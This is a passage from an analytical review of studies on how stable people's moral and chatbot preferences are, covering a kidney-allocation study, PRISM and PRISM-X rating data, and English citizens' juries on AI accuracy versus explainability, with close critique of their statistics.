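Here $A_1$ is patient A's value on the first feature and $\beta_1$ is the weight on that feature. The model is close to the additive model from decision analysis, with some randomness in the choice. A choice is harder when the sum is closer to zero. The researchers estimated the weights from the pairs that did not repeat, then calculated how hard each repeated pair should be for each person.

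People's answers were less stable on pairs that were hard by this measure. Answers were also less stable among people whose rules used more features, and modestly less stable among those who took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability depends on how people make the decision and is not just random noise.

That conclusion seems too strong, because random noise around a fixed rule would also make choices less stable on harder pairs. Suppose a person's weights never change. If the weighted sum favours patient A by 3, the model predicts that she will choose A about 95% of the time. If it favours A by only 1, she will choose A about 73% of the time. She would therefore pick the other patient more than five times as often on the harder pair.

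The measure also makes every pair look hard for a person who answers erratically, because the model fits smaller weights to her choices, which brings every sum closer to zero. Some of the association may therefore reflect only that people who answer erratically on some pairs also do so on others.

### Whether the weights themselves changed

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session, because the repeated pairs can't show whether or how a person's weights changed. They used each model to predict that person's choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is how often a person's models from two sessions agree, corrected for chance. If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.7.

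Agreement fell as the time between two sessions grew. The correlation was −0.12, which is statistically significant but small. (The text calls it positive, though the sign and the caption both make clear that stability declined.)

Sixty answers are few for fitting eight weights, so estimation errors would lower agreement between any two sessions. But if the errors stayed the same size, they would lower it equally for sessions two days apart and sessions eight days apart. The decline in agreement over longer gaps is therefore better evidence of real change than the instability on single pairs. It doesn't show that time itself caused the change, because people who had waited longer had usually also made more choices.

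A person can be stable on one measure and unstable on the other. Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median of each:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Model from session to session | People | How widely the weight was spread over features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Narrowly at first, then more narrowly |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More widely at first, then more narrowly |
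| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Widely throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Most widely throughout |

Because the cutoff is the median, about half the participants had to count as unstable on each measure, however consistent people were overall. But the table does show that participants who were stable on one measure were usually stable on the other, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two.

### Simpler rules or random answers

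The last column of the table uses entropy, which is 0 when one feature has all the weight and about 2.08 when all eight have equal weight. Among people with stable answers, entropy fell over the sessions and the most important feature gained weight. Keswani and colleagues interpret this as people simplifying how they decide. A participant might start by considering dependents, waiting time, crimes and years of life gained, and by the fifth session decide almost entirely on years of life gained.

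The researchers give two reasons why someone might do this, and both predict the same choices. If she is saving effort, the early answers she gave when she considered everything would be the better guide. If she has instead worked out what she thinks matters by making many choices, her later answers would be better.

Ordinary tiredness is not a very good explanation, since the sessions took only 22 minutes and were about two days apart. But boredom with the study could easily build up from session to session. People may also have kept the same rule and become better at applying it. If they made fewer mistakes, the fitted rule would put less weight on features they had never cared about, so it would look simpler even though their real rule had not changed.

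The fitted weights changed a great deal among the 153 people who were unstable on both measures. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have judged each pair on its own terms, or may have answered more randomly. They answered faster than the 55 whose models were stable, which points towards carelessness. But in the sample as a whole, slower answers were associated with less stability, so speed is not a clear sign of carelessness.

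High entropy is ambiguous in the same way. If someone answers at random, the fitted weights are only estimation error and will be scattered over all eight features, much like the weights of someone with an elaborate moral view. The measure of how far the weights moved doesn't resolve this ambiguity either. Keswani and colleagues squared the changes in feature importance between consecutive sessions and added them up. This total can't fall, so it rises from session to session even if every change is estimation error, and it rises faster for people who answer more erratically.

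The design offers one way to separate noise from change, because each repeated pair came up twice in the same session. People are unlikely to revise their moral views within 22 minutes, so how often those two answers disagree is a reasonable estimate of noise. If answers from different sessions disagree more often, the excess suggests that something changed between sessions. Response stability pools all the answers, so it doesn't separate these two rates of disagreement.

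Even a clean separation would not show which changes were improvements. A person who drops criminal record from her rule may have decided it is unfair to consider, or may have stopped reading that line. Researchers would have to ask her which, and Keswani and colleagues call for methods that collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Her reasons would help in deciding whether her earlier or later rule should govern an AI system, but would not settle the question.

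### What people said about their own weights

The 132 people who completed all five sessions also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each of the eight features had influenced their choices. They then ranked the features and could explain their strategy in words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with each feature's importance in the models fitted to people's choices.

This is the closest the study comes to a stated value weight. Unlike people answering the usual survey question, though, the participants had already made 300 choices, so they knew what ranges the features covered. They also reported what had influenced them rather than what ought to count, and someone could consistently say that obesity had influenced her but should not have.

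The ratings matched the fitted weights least well for people whose answers were most stable. Keswani and colleagues think this is because these people relied on few features but said that more features mattered. The difference between the groups was borderline significant and did not appear in the rankings or the written strategies.

The rating scale may partly explain why people seem to overstate their minor concerns. Ratings ran from −3 to 3, and the researchers ignored the sign and converted each person's ratings into shares of their total. Suppose a participant gives years of life gained 90% of the weight and dependents 10%. If she gives dependents any rating other than zero, the most lopsided ratings available are 3 and 1, which become 75% and 25%. So a person with a very simple rule will seem to overstate her minor concerns even if she knows exactly how she decides. Rankings avoid this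 problem, but they don't show how much more one feature counts than another.

The test on the rankings shows only that the groups were about equally accurate, not how accurate they were. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* is more useful for judging accuracy. Across its studies, the average correlation between the weights people reported and those that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. People can therefore often report the weights behind choices they have just made, but it is much less clear that they could have done so before choosing. Keswani and colleagues collected reports only once, at the end, so their study can't show whether the reports themselves would be stable on retest.

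### Predicting people whose answers change

Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict people's choices. One was a small neural network trained on 80% of a single person's answers and used to predict the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model fine-tuned on half of everyone's pooled answers.

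This result is in percentage points, though the paper gives it as "5-16%", which a reader could take for a relative increase. When the researchers trained the network on a single session, its error rate started at about 11% to 14% for the most stable people. A relative increase of 16% would raise that rate by about two percentage points instead of 16.

Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If a person gives her less common answer to a question 20% of the time at random, even a model that captures her rule perfectly will be wrong 20% of the time on that question. Those errors would come from her slips, so an AI system that consistently applied her rule might serve her better than one that predicted her every choice.

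The researchers also checked whether the model's predictions got worse over time, which would suggest that people were moving away from the rule it had learned. Among people who were unstable on both measures, errors rose significantly over time when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session, but the rise was not quite significant when it was trained on the second.

In the regression for networks trained on the first session, the estimated error rate started at about 24% for people unstable on both measures and 14% for those stable on both. Over the remaining four sessions, it rose by roughly four percentage points for the first group and two for the second. Most of the gap was there from the start, as we'd expect if the unstable group's choices were mainly noisy and their rule was changing only slowly.

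A designer has to know whether someone's views have changed or their choices are merely inconsistent, because the two call for conflicting training methods. Methods that give more weight to recent choices suit people whose views have changed, but will treat the latest mistakes of inconsistent people as their real views. Methods that discount noise may treat a change of mind as a mistake.

### Who stayed in the study, and what it implies for briefings

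Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, which required them not to give the kidney to a patient who would gain no years of life and was certain to reject it. Of those, 404 had valid answers from at least three sessions, so the results cover 29% of the people who started, and the self-reports cover at most 9%. The researchers also removed answers with unusual response times.

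Most of this probably makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone who returns three times for a survey about kidneys is likely to be more conscientious than someone who leaves after the first session, and a company that surveys users once will have both in its data. But some of those who left may have been busy, and those who stayed may have been annoyed by the repetition and answered carelessly.

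Keswani and colleagues note that their participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, and that larger changes might appear over periods longer than a few days. Participants received no arguments or new facts about transplants, so the study provides no direct evidence about stability under information. Its figures also can't simply be subtracted from the change in another survey with different questions. But they show that the baseline can vary by a factor of three between questions on the same subject, so a researcher who tests a briefing needs a separate baseline for each question.

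Weights can also be usable even when individual answers are unstable. If the errors are random, they partly cancel out when a researcher estimates a weight from 60 or 300 choices. A researcher who relies on a single importance rating can't average out a careless answer.

The effect of a briefing would be easiest to misread on hard choices. A person who is almost indifferent between two patients may switch because of a good argument or for no reason at all. If a briefing study found that most of the switching was on the hard pairs, that pattern alone would not show that the briefing had any effect.

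## What chatbot users said mattered, what they rated highly, and what they said two years later

In the kidney study, people described their weights only after making 300 choices. Companies usually ask users what they want from a chatbot before the users have compared any answers. For PRISM, the collection of rated chatbot conversations mentioned earlier, researchers first asked 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 what mattered to them in an AI's responses. Of these, 1,396 then talked to chatbots and rated the answers.

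### Importance before and reasons after

The survey covered eight attributes. Each item began "It is important that an AI language model" and ended with a phrase such as "produces factual and informative responses", and people answered on a slider from 0 to 100. The answers are importance ratings, because the items didn't specify how much of an attribute people would get or what they would give up for it. People could therefore rate everything highly. Of those who went on to chat, 33 gave the same number to all seven attributes that the researchers later asked about again.

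Each participant then held up to seven conversations, some on any topic she liked, some about her values and some about a controversial subject. Up to four of the 21 chatbots available at the time answered her opening prompt. The researchers had told the chatbots to keep their answers under 50 words. She rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that she couldn't see, and continued with the chatbot she had rated highest. After the conversation, she rated how well that chatbot's first answer did on each attribute, then how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it over the others.

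Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper, give the averages:

| Attribute | Importance in general, before chatting | Importance as a reason for the choice | How well the chosen answer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 72.1 | 85.1 |
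| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Reflecting the user's values | 54.2 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

The two columns of importance measure different things. The first is about AI in general, and the second is about one choice among a few short answers. The nine-point drop for factuality and the thirteen-point rise for values therefore don't show that people's priorities changed once they met real answers. Attribute range matters here too, because how much a quality counts as a reason for choosing depends on how much the answers differ on it. Someone who considers safety vital may ask for a pasta recipe and get four harmless replies, in which case safety can't be her reason for preferring one of them.

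People could also mark a reason as not applicable, and the averages exclude those answers. They marked values as not applicable after 21% of the conversations on topics they chose, but after only about 5% of those in which the researchers had asked them to discuss their values. If every "not applicable" counted as the lowest score, the average for values as a reason would fall from 67 to about 59, which would remove more than half of the apparent rise. The design also made values come up more than they would in ordinary use, since the researchers asked people to discuss them in about three conversations in ten. We therefore can't tell from the table whether anyone's weights changed.

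### Whether stated priorities appear in the ratings

A better test is to compare people with each other. If stated weights reflect what people value, someone who ranks factuality first should favor factual answers more in their ratings than someone who ranks it last.

Because many importance ratings were near the top of the scale, Chen and colleagues converted them into relative priorities. They subtracted each person's average from each of her seven ratings, then divided by her standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are. Suppose a user's ratings, in the order of the table, are 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 70 and 50. Her average is 80 and her standard deviation is about 15, so helpfulness, at 95, gets a relative priority of about +1, and values, at 50, gets about −2. Another user whose ratings are all 20 points lower has the same relative priorities.

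In simplified form, their model of a rating is:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha + \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_k)\,x_k$$

Here $\alpha$ takes a separate value for each conversation, so the model compares only answers to the same prompt. The term $x_k$ is how many standard deviations an answer is above or below the others on attribute $k$. For that attribute, $\beta_k$ is the average person's weight, $S_k$ is the rater's relative priority, and $\gamma_k$ is how much a higher priority adds to the weight. If $\gamma_k$ is zero, people who said the attribute mattered more did not give it more weight in their ratings. The full model also adjusts for which chatbot wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

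The difficulty is measuring $x_k$, because nobody had scored the 29,347 answers for factuality or safety. Chen and colleagues tried three measures:

- Text proxies are simple scores that a program computes from the answer. The proxy for factuality counts numbers and capitalised words, and the one for safety counts cautionary phrases such as "please be careful".
- Composites combine all twelve text features in the study, weighting each by how well it predicted people's own judgements of an attribute.
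- Other users' perceptions ignore the wording of the answer. Each answer gets the average score that other participants gave to answers from the same chatbot.

With all three measures in one model, the average of the seven $\gamma_k$ was:

| Measure of the attribute | Average $\gamma$ | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text proxies | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Composites | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other users' perceptions | 0.85 | 0.23 |

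This comparison is exploratory. Chen and colleagues wrote a plan before fitting any model to the ratings, but did not register it publicly. The main test in the plan used text proxies alone and gave an average of 0.09 (standard error 0.08), which is no clear sign of a link. They planned to use other users' perceptions only as a secondary check, and added the composites and the three-way comparison afterwards.

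The text proxies were mostly poor measures, so the result based on them is not good evidence that people don't know what they value. Answers with more numbers and names seemed hardly more factual to people, and even invented dates and places raise an answer's score on the factuality proxy. Cautionary phrases did not make answers seem safer.

Other users' perceptions do better, but this may be because some chatbots were better at everything. Across the 21 chatbots, the average correlation between scores for different attributes was 0.92. Chen and colleagues checked this explanation by pairing each priority with the wrong attribute, so that a priority for safety, for instance, might be paired with perceived creativity. The average $\gamma$ fell to −0.06, from 0.93 when perceptions were the only measure in the model, so the link seems specific to the attribute people named. It was weakest for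 values, at 0.17 in the joint model, which makes sense because a chatbot that reflects other people's values may not reflect a particular user's.

People also gave perception scores only to the answers they had chosen, so a chatbot's average reflects its best answers. Averaging over many people removes noise that remains in a measure of a single answer, which could explain some of the scores' advantage over text proxies. After correction for multiple comparisons, the composites did not differ significantly from either of the other measures.

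The link is also small. With a $\gamma$ of 0.85, an improvement of one standard deviation in an attribute is worth 1.7 rating points more to a user whose relative priority for it is +1 than to a user whose priority is −1. By comparison, the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. The true link is probably stronger, because a chatbot's average reputation is a crude guide to any one answer.

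### Length, and what people asked for in writing

Length, which wasn't among the survey's attributes, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.56 more points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.58 for coherence. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, while refusals and reminders that the speaker was an AI were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower.

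The preference for longer answers need not be a bias. People also judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, and an extra sentence may well add a fact. Half the answers had 57 words or fewer, so the result comes mostly from comparisons between short answers. Someone who prefers 70 words to 45 may still dislike an answer of 700. When people compared two answers from the same chatbot later in a conversation, the association with length was only 1.84 points. Chen and colleagues had also seen a link between length and ratings before they wrote their plan, and they don't present it as a discovery.

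Chen and colleagues used rules to find requests about length in the comments people could write after each conversation. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked for a shorter one. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less. If the relationship is linear, someone who asked in one of five other conversations would give length a weight of about 4.3 instead of 5.56, and someone who asked in all five would give it a weight slightly below zero. The association was weaker but still clear when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Relative priorities added no detectable information about how much a person rewarded length.

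These results don't show that written comments are better than sliders. The comments were about length and none of the sliders was, so a fair comparison would need a slider for length. People also set the sliders before reading any answers, but wrote their comments after reading several. Judged against an independent reader, the rules for identifying requests missed about four in five, and about a quarter of what they flagged was not a request. The analysis was also exploratory.

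Oddly, requests for shorter answers had no detectable association with the weight on length in the same conversation. Perhaps people complain about length just after choosing a long answer they liked for other reasons.

### Predicting what a person will prefer

If stated priorities or past ratings show what an individual wants, they should help predict which of two answers she will prefer. Chen and colleagues tested this on conversations that they had kept out of the training data. A pooled model with no personal information put 65.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They then added or changed one thing at a time:

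| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Importance sliders combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Importance sliders combined with other users' perceptions | 0.02 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| The person's own weights on text features, from her other ratings | −0.02 |
| The person's taste for particular chatbots | 0.13 |
| The person's written comments on other conversations | 0.13 |
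| No personal information, but a more flexible pooled model | 1.11 |

Out of 10,000 pairs, using the best personal information gives 13 more correct predictions, while using the better pooled model gives 111 more. Written comments were the only personal information with a 95% interval above zero, and only just above it (0.02 to 0.24 percentage points). With twelve comparisons and no correction for multiple testing, that could easily be luck. Chen and colleagues had planned to compare sources of information, but they added this full version of the comparison later. The planned version also showed no clear gain from sliders or from a person's own ratings.

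People want different things, even though the gains are small. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people place on length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17, on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers.

But half a dozen conversations are too few to estimate one person's weights reliably. When the researchers randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the person's weights from each, the two sets of estimates correlated at only about 0.02. The correlation never exceeded 0.044 even in simulations where people's weights really did differ by the estimated amount. In the kidney study, by comparison, each person made 60 choices per session.

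The reasons people gave for their choices were much more repeatable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between the two halves. Some of that repeatability comes from people who rate everything highly. When the researchers looked only at how each person rated one reason relative to the others, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.54. Constructed preferences can also be repeatable, so repeatability doesn't show that the reasons explain people's choices.

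*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation on the people who had supplied the preference data. In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary version of Llama, an open model. The researchers trained the second on everyone's 2023 ratings, and the third on the same ratings with an adjustment for each participant's own. The fourth received a written description of the user, which for some participants contained only demographic facts.

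When participants chose among the four opening answers, they picked the individually adjusted chatbot 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the ordinary version 22.0%, and the one with the written description 17.7%. The gap between the top two was of borderline statistical significance, and it was not significant when people ranked the chatbots after longer conversations. The preferences people had in common in their 2023 ratings were therefore still useful nearly two years later, while their individual differences added little.

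Both trained chatbots wrote longer answers, which complicates the comparison. Each extra 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the individually adjusted chatbot kept a significant lead over the ordinary one, but the pooled chatbot lost much of its lead. Individual ratings may therefore be more useful than the first comparison suggests. The chatbot with the written description gave the shortest answers, which accounts for much of its poor result, so that result is weak evidence against using what people say about themselves.

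### Different ratings for the same answer

Some choices are hard to predict because people are inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people in PRISM who had rated the same answer from the same chatbot to the same prompt more than once. The two ratings of the Kanye answer mentioned earlier come from this search. Another participant typed "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

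The search found 44 cases with an average difference of 35 points, but it kept only differences of at least 15 points, so it doesn't give a rate. The paper also reports how often the same person gave such different scores to very similar items. For PRISM, this share is 19.91% in one table and 54.94% in another, at the same similarity threshold, so neither figure is safe to use as a retest rate.

The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to problems such as careless reading and judged that one reflected a real but unsettled view. This classification depends heavily on their judgement of what people could care about. They saw no plausible basis for a preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

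Someone who rates by comparison could give the same greeting quite different scores without being careless or lacking a view. In an opening turn, the participant saw the greeting beside answers from other chatbots, and the search did not require those answers to match. The greeting could look fine next to a garbled reply and dull next to a warmer one.

PRISM-X offers a more useful measure of inconsistency. Participants both rated and ranked the four chatbots at the end of each set of conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that the highest-rated chatbot was also ranked first 68.8% of the time, and that the ratings and rankings disagreed on roughly one pair of chatbots in five.

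If each answer contains independent errors, as in the earlier two-survey example, this means each puts about 12% of pairs in the wrong order. Someone who knew a person's tastes perfectly would then predict only about 88% of her answers. That is well above the pooled model's 65.8% in PRISM, so noise probably isn't the only reason prediction was difficult there. But the studies used different answers and chatbots, and a retest days later would probably show more disagreement than two questions asked together.

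In PluriHarms, a separate dataset from PRISM, people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They counted people as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme such as privacy, compared with their ratings of randomly grouped prompts, so the 18.6% is not a retest rate. A person who distinguishes sharply between mild and serious requests within a theme would also look inconsistent on this measure. The result shows that the choice of raters can matter a great deal, but not that the people removed had no real views.

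PluriHarms contains a closer test, in which the same person rated two differently worded prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

### The same instruction after 22 months

Before they chatted in 2023, PRISM participants also wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. About 22 months later, Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 returning participants their statements and asked whether these still reflected their preferences. 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed.

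Participants could also edit the text, and 46.8% did. At most 8.0% had not agreed that the text still represented them, so at least 38.8% agreed and then edited it anyway.

Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small, with an average Levenshtein distance of 121. This is the number of single-character additions, deletions or replacements it takes to turn one text into the other. But 121 characters is about 20 words, or a fair-sized sentence, and the texts were only two to five sentences long. The distance also doesn't measure changes in meaning. Deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning by changing only a few characters, while rephrasing a sentence may change a hundred without altering what the writer wants.

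The researchers also used a language model to extract the particular preferences in the texts and group them. Only the preference for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people. These are net changes, so many more people could have added or dropped a preference than the figures show. If the later figures come from the edited texts, the whole 7.6-point rise came from the 46.8% of participants who made edits, since the rest left their text unchanged. That would be a net gain of about 16 points among those who made edits.

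The 92% is therefore weak evidence that people would give the same answer again. A proper retest hides the first answer, as the kidney study did, but these participants read their own words and only had to approve them. Many people would also approve a stranger's request for honest, clear and helpful answers. Showing some participants someone else's text would have revealed how much of the agreement was specific to their own preferences.

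Returning was also voluntary, and only about a third of the original 1,500 participants did. Those who came back for a 52-minute study of chatbots may have been more interested in the subject in 2023 than those who didn't, and Converse's results suggest that interested people give steadier answers. People who had lost patience with AI, or whose views had changed for some other reason, may have been less likely to return.

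Even if the text of the instructions had stayed the same, it would be weak evidence that people's weights were stable, because the instructions contained no numerical weights. A person who wrote "be accurate and respect my privacy" in 2023 could still agree with every word in 2025, even if she had reversed which of the two she would give up first.

Repeating the 0–100 importance ratings would have been more informative. Kirk and colleagues say their data include stated preferences from both periods, but the main text of *PRISM-X* reports no second round of these ratings. Chen and colleagues, who used the 2023 data, note that PRISM measured priorities only once and that the stability of those priorities over time has not been tested.

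People gained a lot of experience with chatbots over the 22 months. Among those who returned, the share using chatbots daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. Few of them disowned what they had written at the start, which is mildly reassuring about broad wishes. But daily use is a poor substitute for balanced information, because a person can use a chatbot every day without learning what happens to her conversations.

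## Citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation in AI decisions

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. Unlike the participants in the kidney study and PRISM, the jurors heard both sides of the argument. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned the juries with a patient-safety research centre in Manchester. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues reported the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021).

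Eighteen jurors met in Coventry and another 18 in Manchester. The organisers chose them from 451 applicants so that they roughly matched the population of England, and paid them £500 each. Over the first two days, a statistician and a lawyer gave neutral accounts of the trade-off and of data protection law. A computer scientist then argued for accuracy and a robot ethicist argued for explanation. An oversight panel of three people with no stake in the outcome checked the scenarios, presentations and questionnaires for bias.

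The jurors then compared three hypothetical systems:

| System | How it works | Accuracy | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Follows "if-then" rules written by human experts | 75%, below a human expert | Full: people can trace the reasoning from start to end |
| B | Random forest, an older form of machine learning | 85%, about the same as a human expert | Partial: people can see which facts mattered, but not how |
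| C | Deep neural network | 95%, above a human expert | None |

The organisers picked these accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, and didn't claim that real systems perform like this.

### How the jurors voted

Each jury considered four uses of AI, always with the same three systems. One was diagnosing strokes, and another was shortlisting job applicants. The third was deciding which patients should get priority for a kidney because their bodies were unlikely to reject it. The fourth was choosing which people charged with minor offences should get a rehabilitation programme instead of going to court. After discussing each case in small groups, the jurors voted anonymously:

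| | Stroke | Recruitment | Kidney transplant | Criminal justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes for A (75%, full explanation) | 0 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| Votes for B (85%, partial explanation) | 5 | 20 | 2 | 13 |
| Votes for C (95%, no explanation) | 31 | 9 | 33 | 8 |
| Called an explanation very or fairly important | 10 | 24 | 13 | 26 |

These totals imply that at least 25 of the 36 jurors chose different systems for kidneys and criminal justice, although they don't show how each juror voted across the four cases. At most one juror can have chosen A for both kidneys and criminal justice, at most two B, and at most eight C, so no more than 11 chose the same system in both cases.

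One general weight for accuracy would therefore misdescribe most of these jurors. C won 81 of the 144 votes overall, but a designer who used C everywhere would be going against 27 jurors on recruitment and 28 on criminal justice.

The jurors were probably not just changing their minds as the week went on. They took the cases in the order shown in the table, so the vote for C fell from 31 to 9, rose to 33, then fell to 8.

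The importance ratings in the last row of the table would have been a poor guide to the vote. For kidney transplants, 13 jurors called an explanation very or fairly important, but 33 voted for the system that gives none, so at least ten must have done both. Those answers are consistent, because the rating question didn't include the loss of accuracy that comes with an explanation.

### Whether their values differed between cases

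The jurors' reasons suggest that an explanation was useful for different things in different cases. For strokes, they thought a more accurate diagnosis would save lives, and one mentioned evidence that most patients don't ask how doctors reached it. For kidneys, they felt patients mainly needed to know they had a match. One juror compared this to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know what order the balls came out in. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, jurors thought an explanation could help an offender change and help people challenge a biased decision.

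Accuracy also meant different things in different cases. A wrong stroke diagnosis can kill someone, but in recruitment the jurors didn't think there was necessarily one best person for the job. So although accuracy ranged from 75% to 95% in all four cases, what people stood to gain from those 20 points varied enormously. A juror could easily have weighted accuracy and explanation differently from case to case without changing her underlying values, voting for C on strokes and A on criminal justice while caring just as much in both about saving lives and giving people a fair chance.

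According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*, most jurors placed less importance on explanations when they wouldn't expect a human to give one. Many may have followed this rule throughout. Only one juror thought an AI decision needed explaining where a human would not normally explain theirs, and none thought every AI decision needed an explanation.

Some votes may also reflect doubts about the accuracy figures. One juror didn't think AI could discern something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. A juror who doesn't believe the 95% figure has a reason to reject C even if she values accuracy most.

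The witnesses differed between scenarios too. As van der Veer and colleagues note, the healthcare scenarios included a kidney patient and someone who supports stroke patients, while the other two relied on people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. Hearing from a rejected applicant or a defendant might have shifted the votes, probably towards explanation. But the Royal Society for Arts ran separate juries, and their concerns also varied by domain. *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* lists human oversight in criminal justice, empathy in healthcare and a lack of explainability in recruitment.

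### The two juries disagreed about recruitment

The Coventry and Manchester juries voted similarly on everything except recruitment. In Manchester, each system got six votes. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose B, one chose A and three chose C. The juries met a week apart, saw the same presentations and had the same two facilitators from the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed citizens' juries.

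If we divided the 36 votes at random into two groups of 18, the votes for B would split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 2% of the time. With four cases, the chance of at least one such split is about 7%. The true chance is probably higher, because the calculation treats the votes as independent, but the jurors discussed the case before voting and one persuasive person could have moved several votes. The difference between the juries may therefore be a coincidence, or an effect of who happened to be in the room. Either way, a regulator who had held only the Coventry jury would have received a clear recommendation for B, while one who had held only the Manchester jury would have received no recommendation.

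### No before-and-after vote

Before the juries met, the organisers asked applicants how comfortable they were with the idea of automated systems making more decisions without human intervention as the systems become more accurate and consistent. Of the 36 people who became jurors, 15 were not very comfortable and eight were not at all comfortable. At least 20 of these 23 later voted for C on kidney transplants.

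All three systems on offer were automated, so jurors who disliked automation could not vote against it. They could reasonably pick the system that made the fewest mistakes and still feel uncomfortable. The first question was also about automated decisions in general, while the vote was about kidneys. For both reasons, the vote doesn't show that the jurors learned to trust AI.

The organisers used the comfort question to make sure that the jurors' prior views matched those in a national survey. Neither the article nor the ICO report gives results for any question that the jurors answered both before and after the sessions. The juries show that people's considered preferences depended on the domain, but because there was no opening vote on the same three systems, they don't show whether five days of evidence and discussion changed those preferences.

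### A survey with fewer differences between domains

A larger survey, *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), found that people's priorities varied less. It covered 777 people in the United States, recruited online in 2025. Each participant considered automated decisions in one domain, which was medical insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages. They then made four choices between properties that included accuracy, fairness, privacy and resistance to manipulation, but not explanation.

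In one of these choices, the AI system unfairly favoured brunettes, and correcting this made its decisions less accurate. Participants chose from four options, ranging from strong favouritism with correct decisions to no favouritism with "highly incorrect" ones. The share who chose one of the two options that prioritised accuracy was 80% for sentencing, 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring, and the domains did not differ significantly.

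Bosri and colleagues tested eight such trade-offs and report significant differences between domains for two, both of which set fairness against privacy. Their table also shows a third with a p-value of 0.034, below their threshold of 0.05, which set resistance to manipulation against hiding whether someone's data had trained the system. This result is weak evidence because they ran eight tests. The question may also have been faulty, since one of the four options in the printed version for prison sentencing is the worst on both counts.

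In the first of the two clear cases, a fairer system would let the company work out something private about applicants. In hiring, where this was whether they had a criminal record, 76% of people still chose the fairer options, but only 40% did in mortgages, where it was whether they belonged to a minority group. These are different losses of privacy, though, and some participants thought employers ought to know about a criminal record anyway.

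The second case is better evidence that the domain matters, because all four domains involved the same private fact, the number of women in the training data. The fairer options got 73% for sentencing and 67% for hiring, but only 44% for insurance and 43% for mortgages. However, participants had just seen the question about personal information, which may have influenced these answers.

Bosri and colleagues describe people's preferences as highly dependent on context. That fits the two fairness and privacy trade-offs much better than the other six. It also seems at first to fit the juries better than it fits the survey, but there are several reasons why the two studies could differ without contradicting each other:

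- The survey had no scenario about medical treatment, and the big gap in the juries was between healthcare and everything else. The jury votes on recruitment and criminal justice were fairly similar. If we treat them as votes from two separate groups, as the survey's test does for its domains, the difference is not significant (p is about 0.11).
- Each juror voted on all four cases and could compare them directly. Each survey participant saw only one, so differences between people add noise to any comparison of domains.
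- The jurors had five days and exact accuracy figures. The survey took about 15 minutes and used words such as "slightly" and "moderately", which people may interpret differently for a prison sentence and an insurance premium.
- The survey asked people to imagine being the applicant or the prisoner. The jurors were choosing a system for an organisation such as the NHS to use on everybody.
- The samples differed in country and in how the researchers recruited them.

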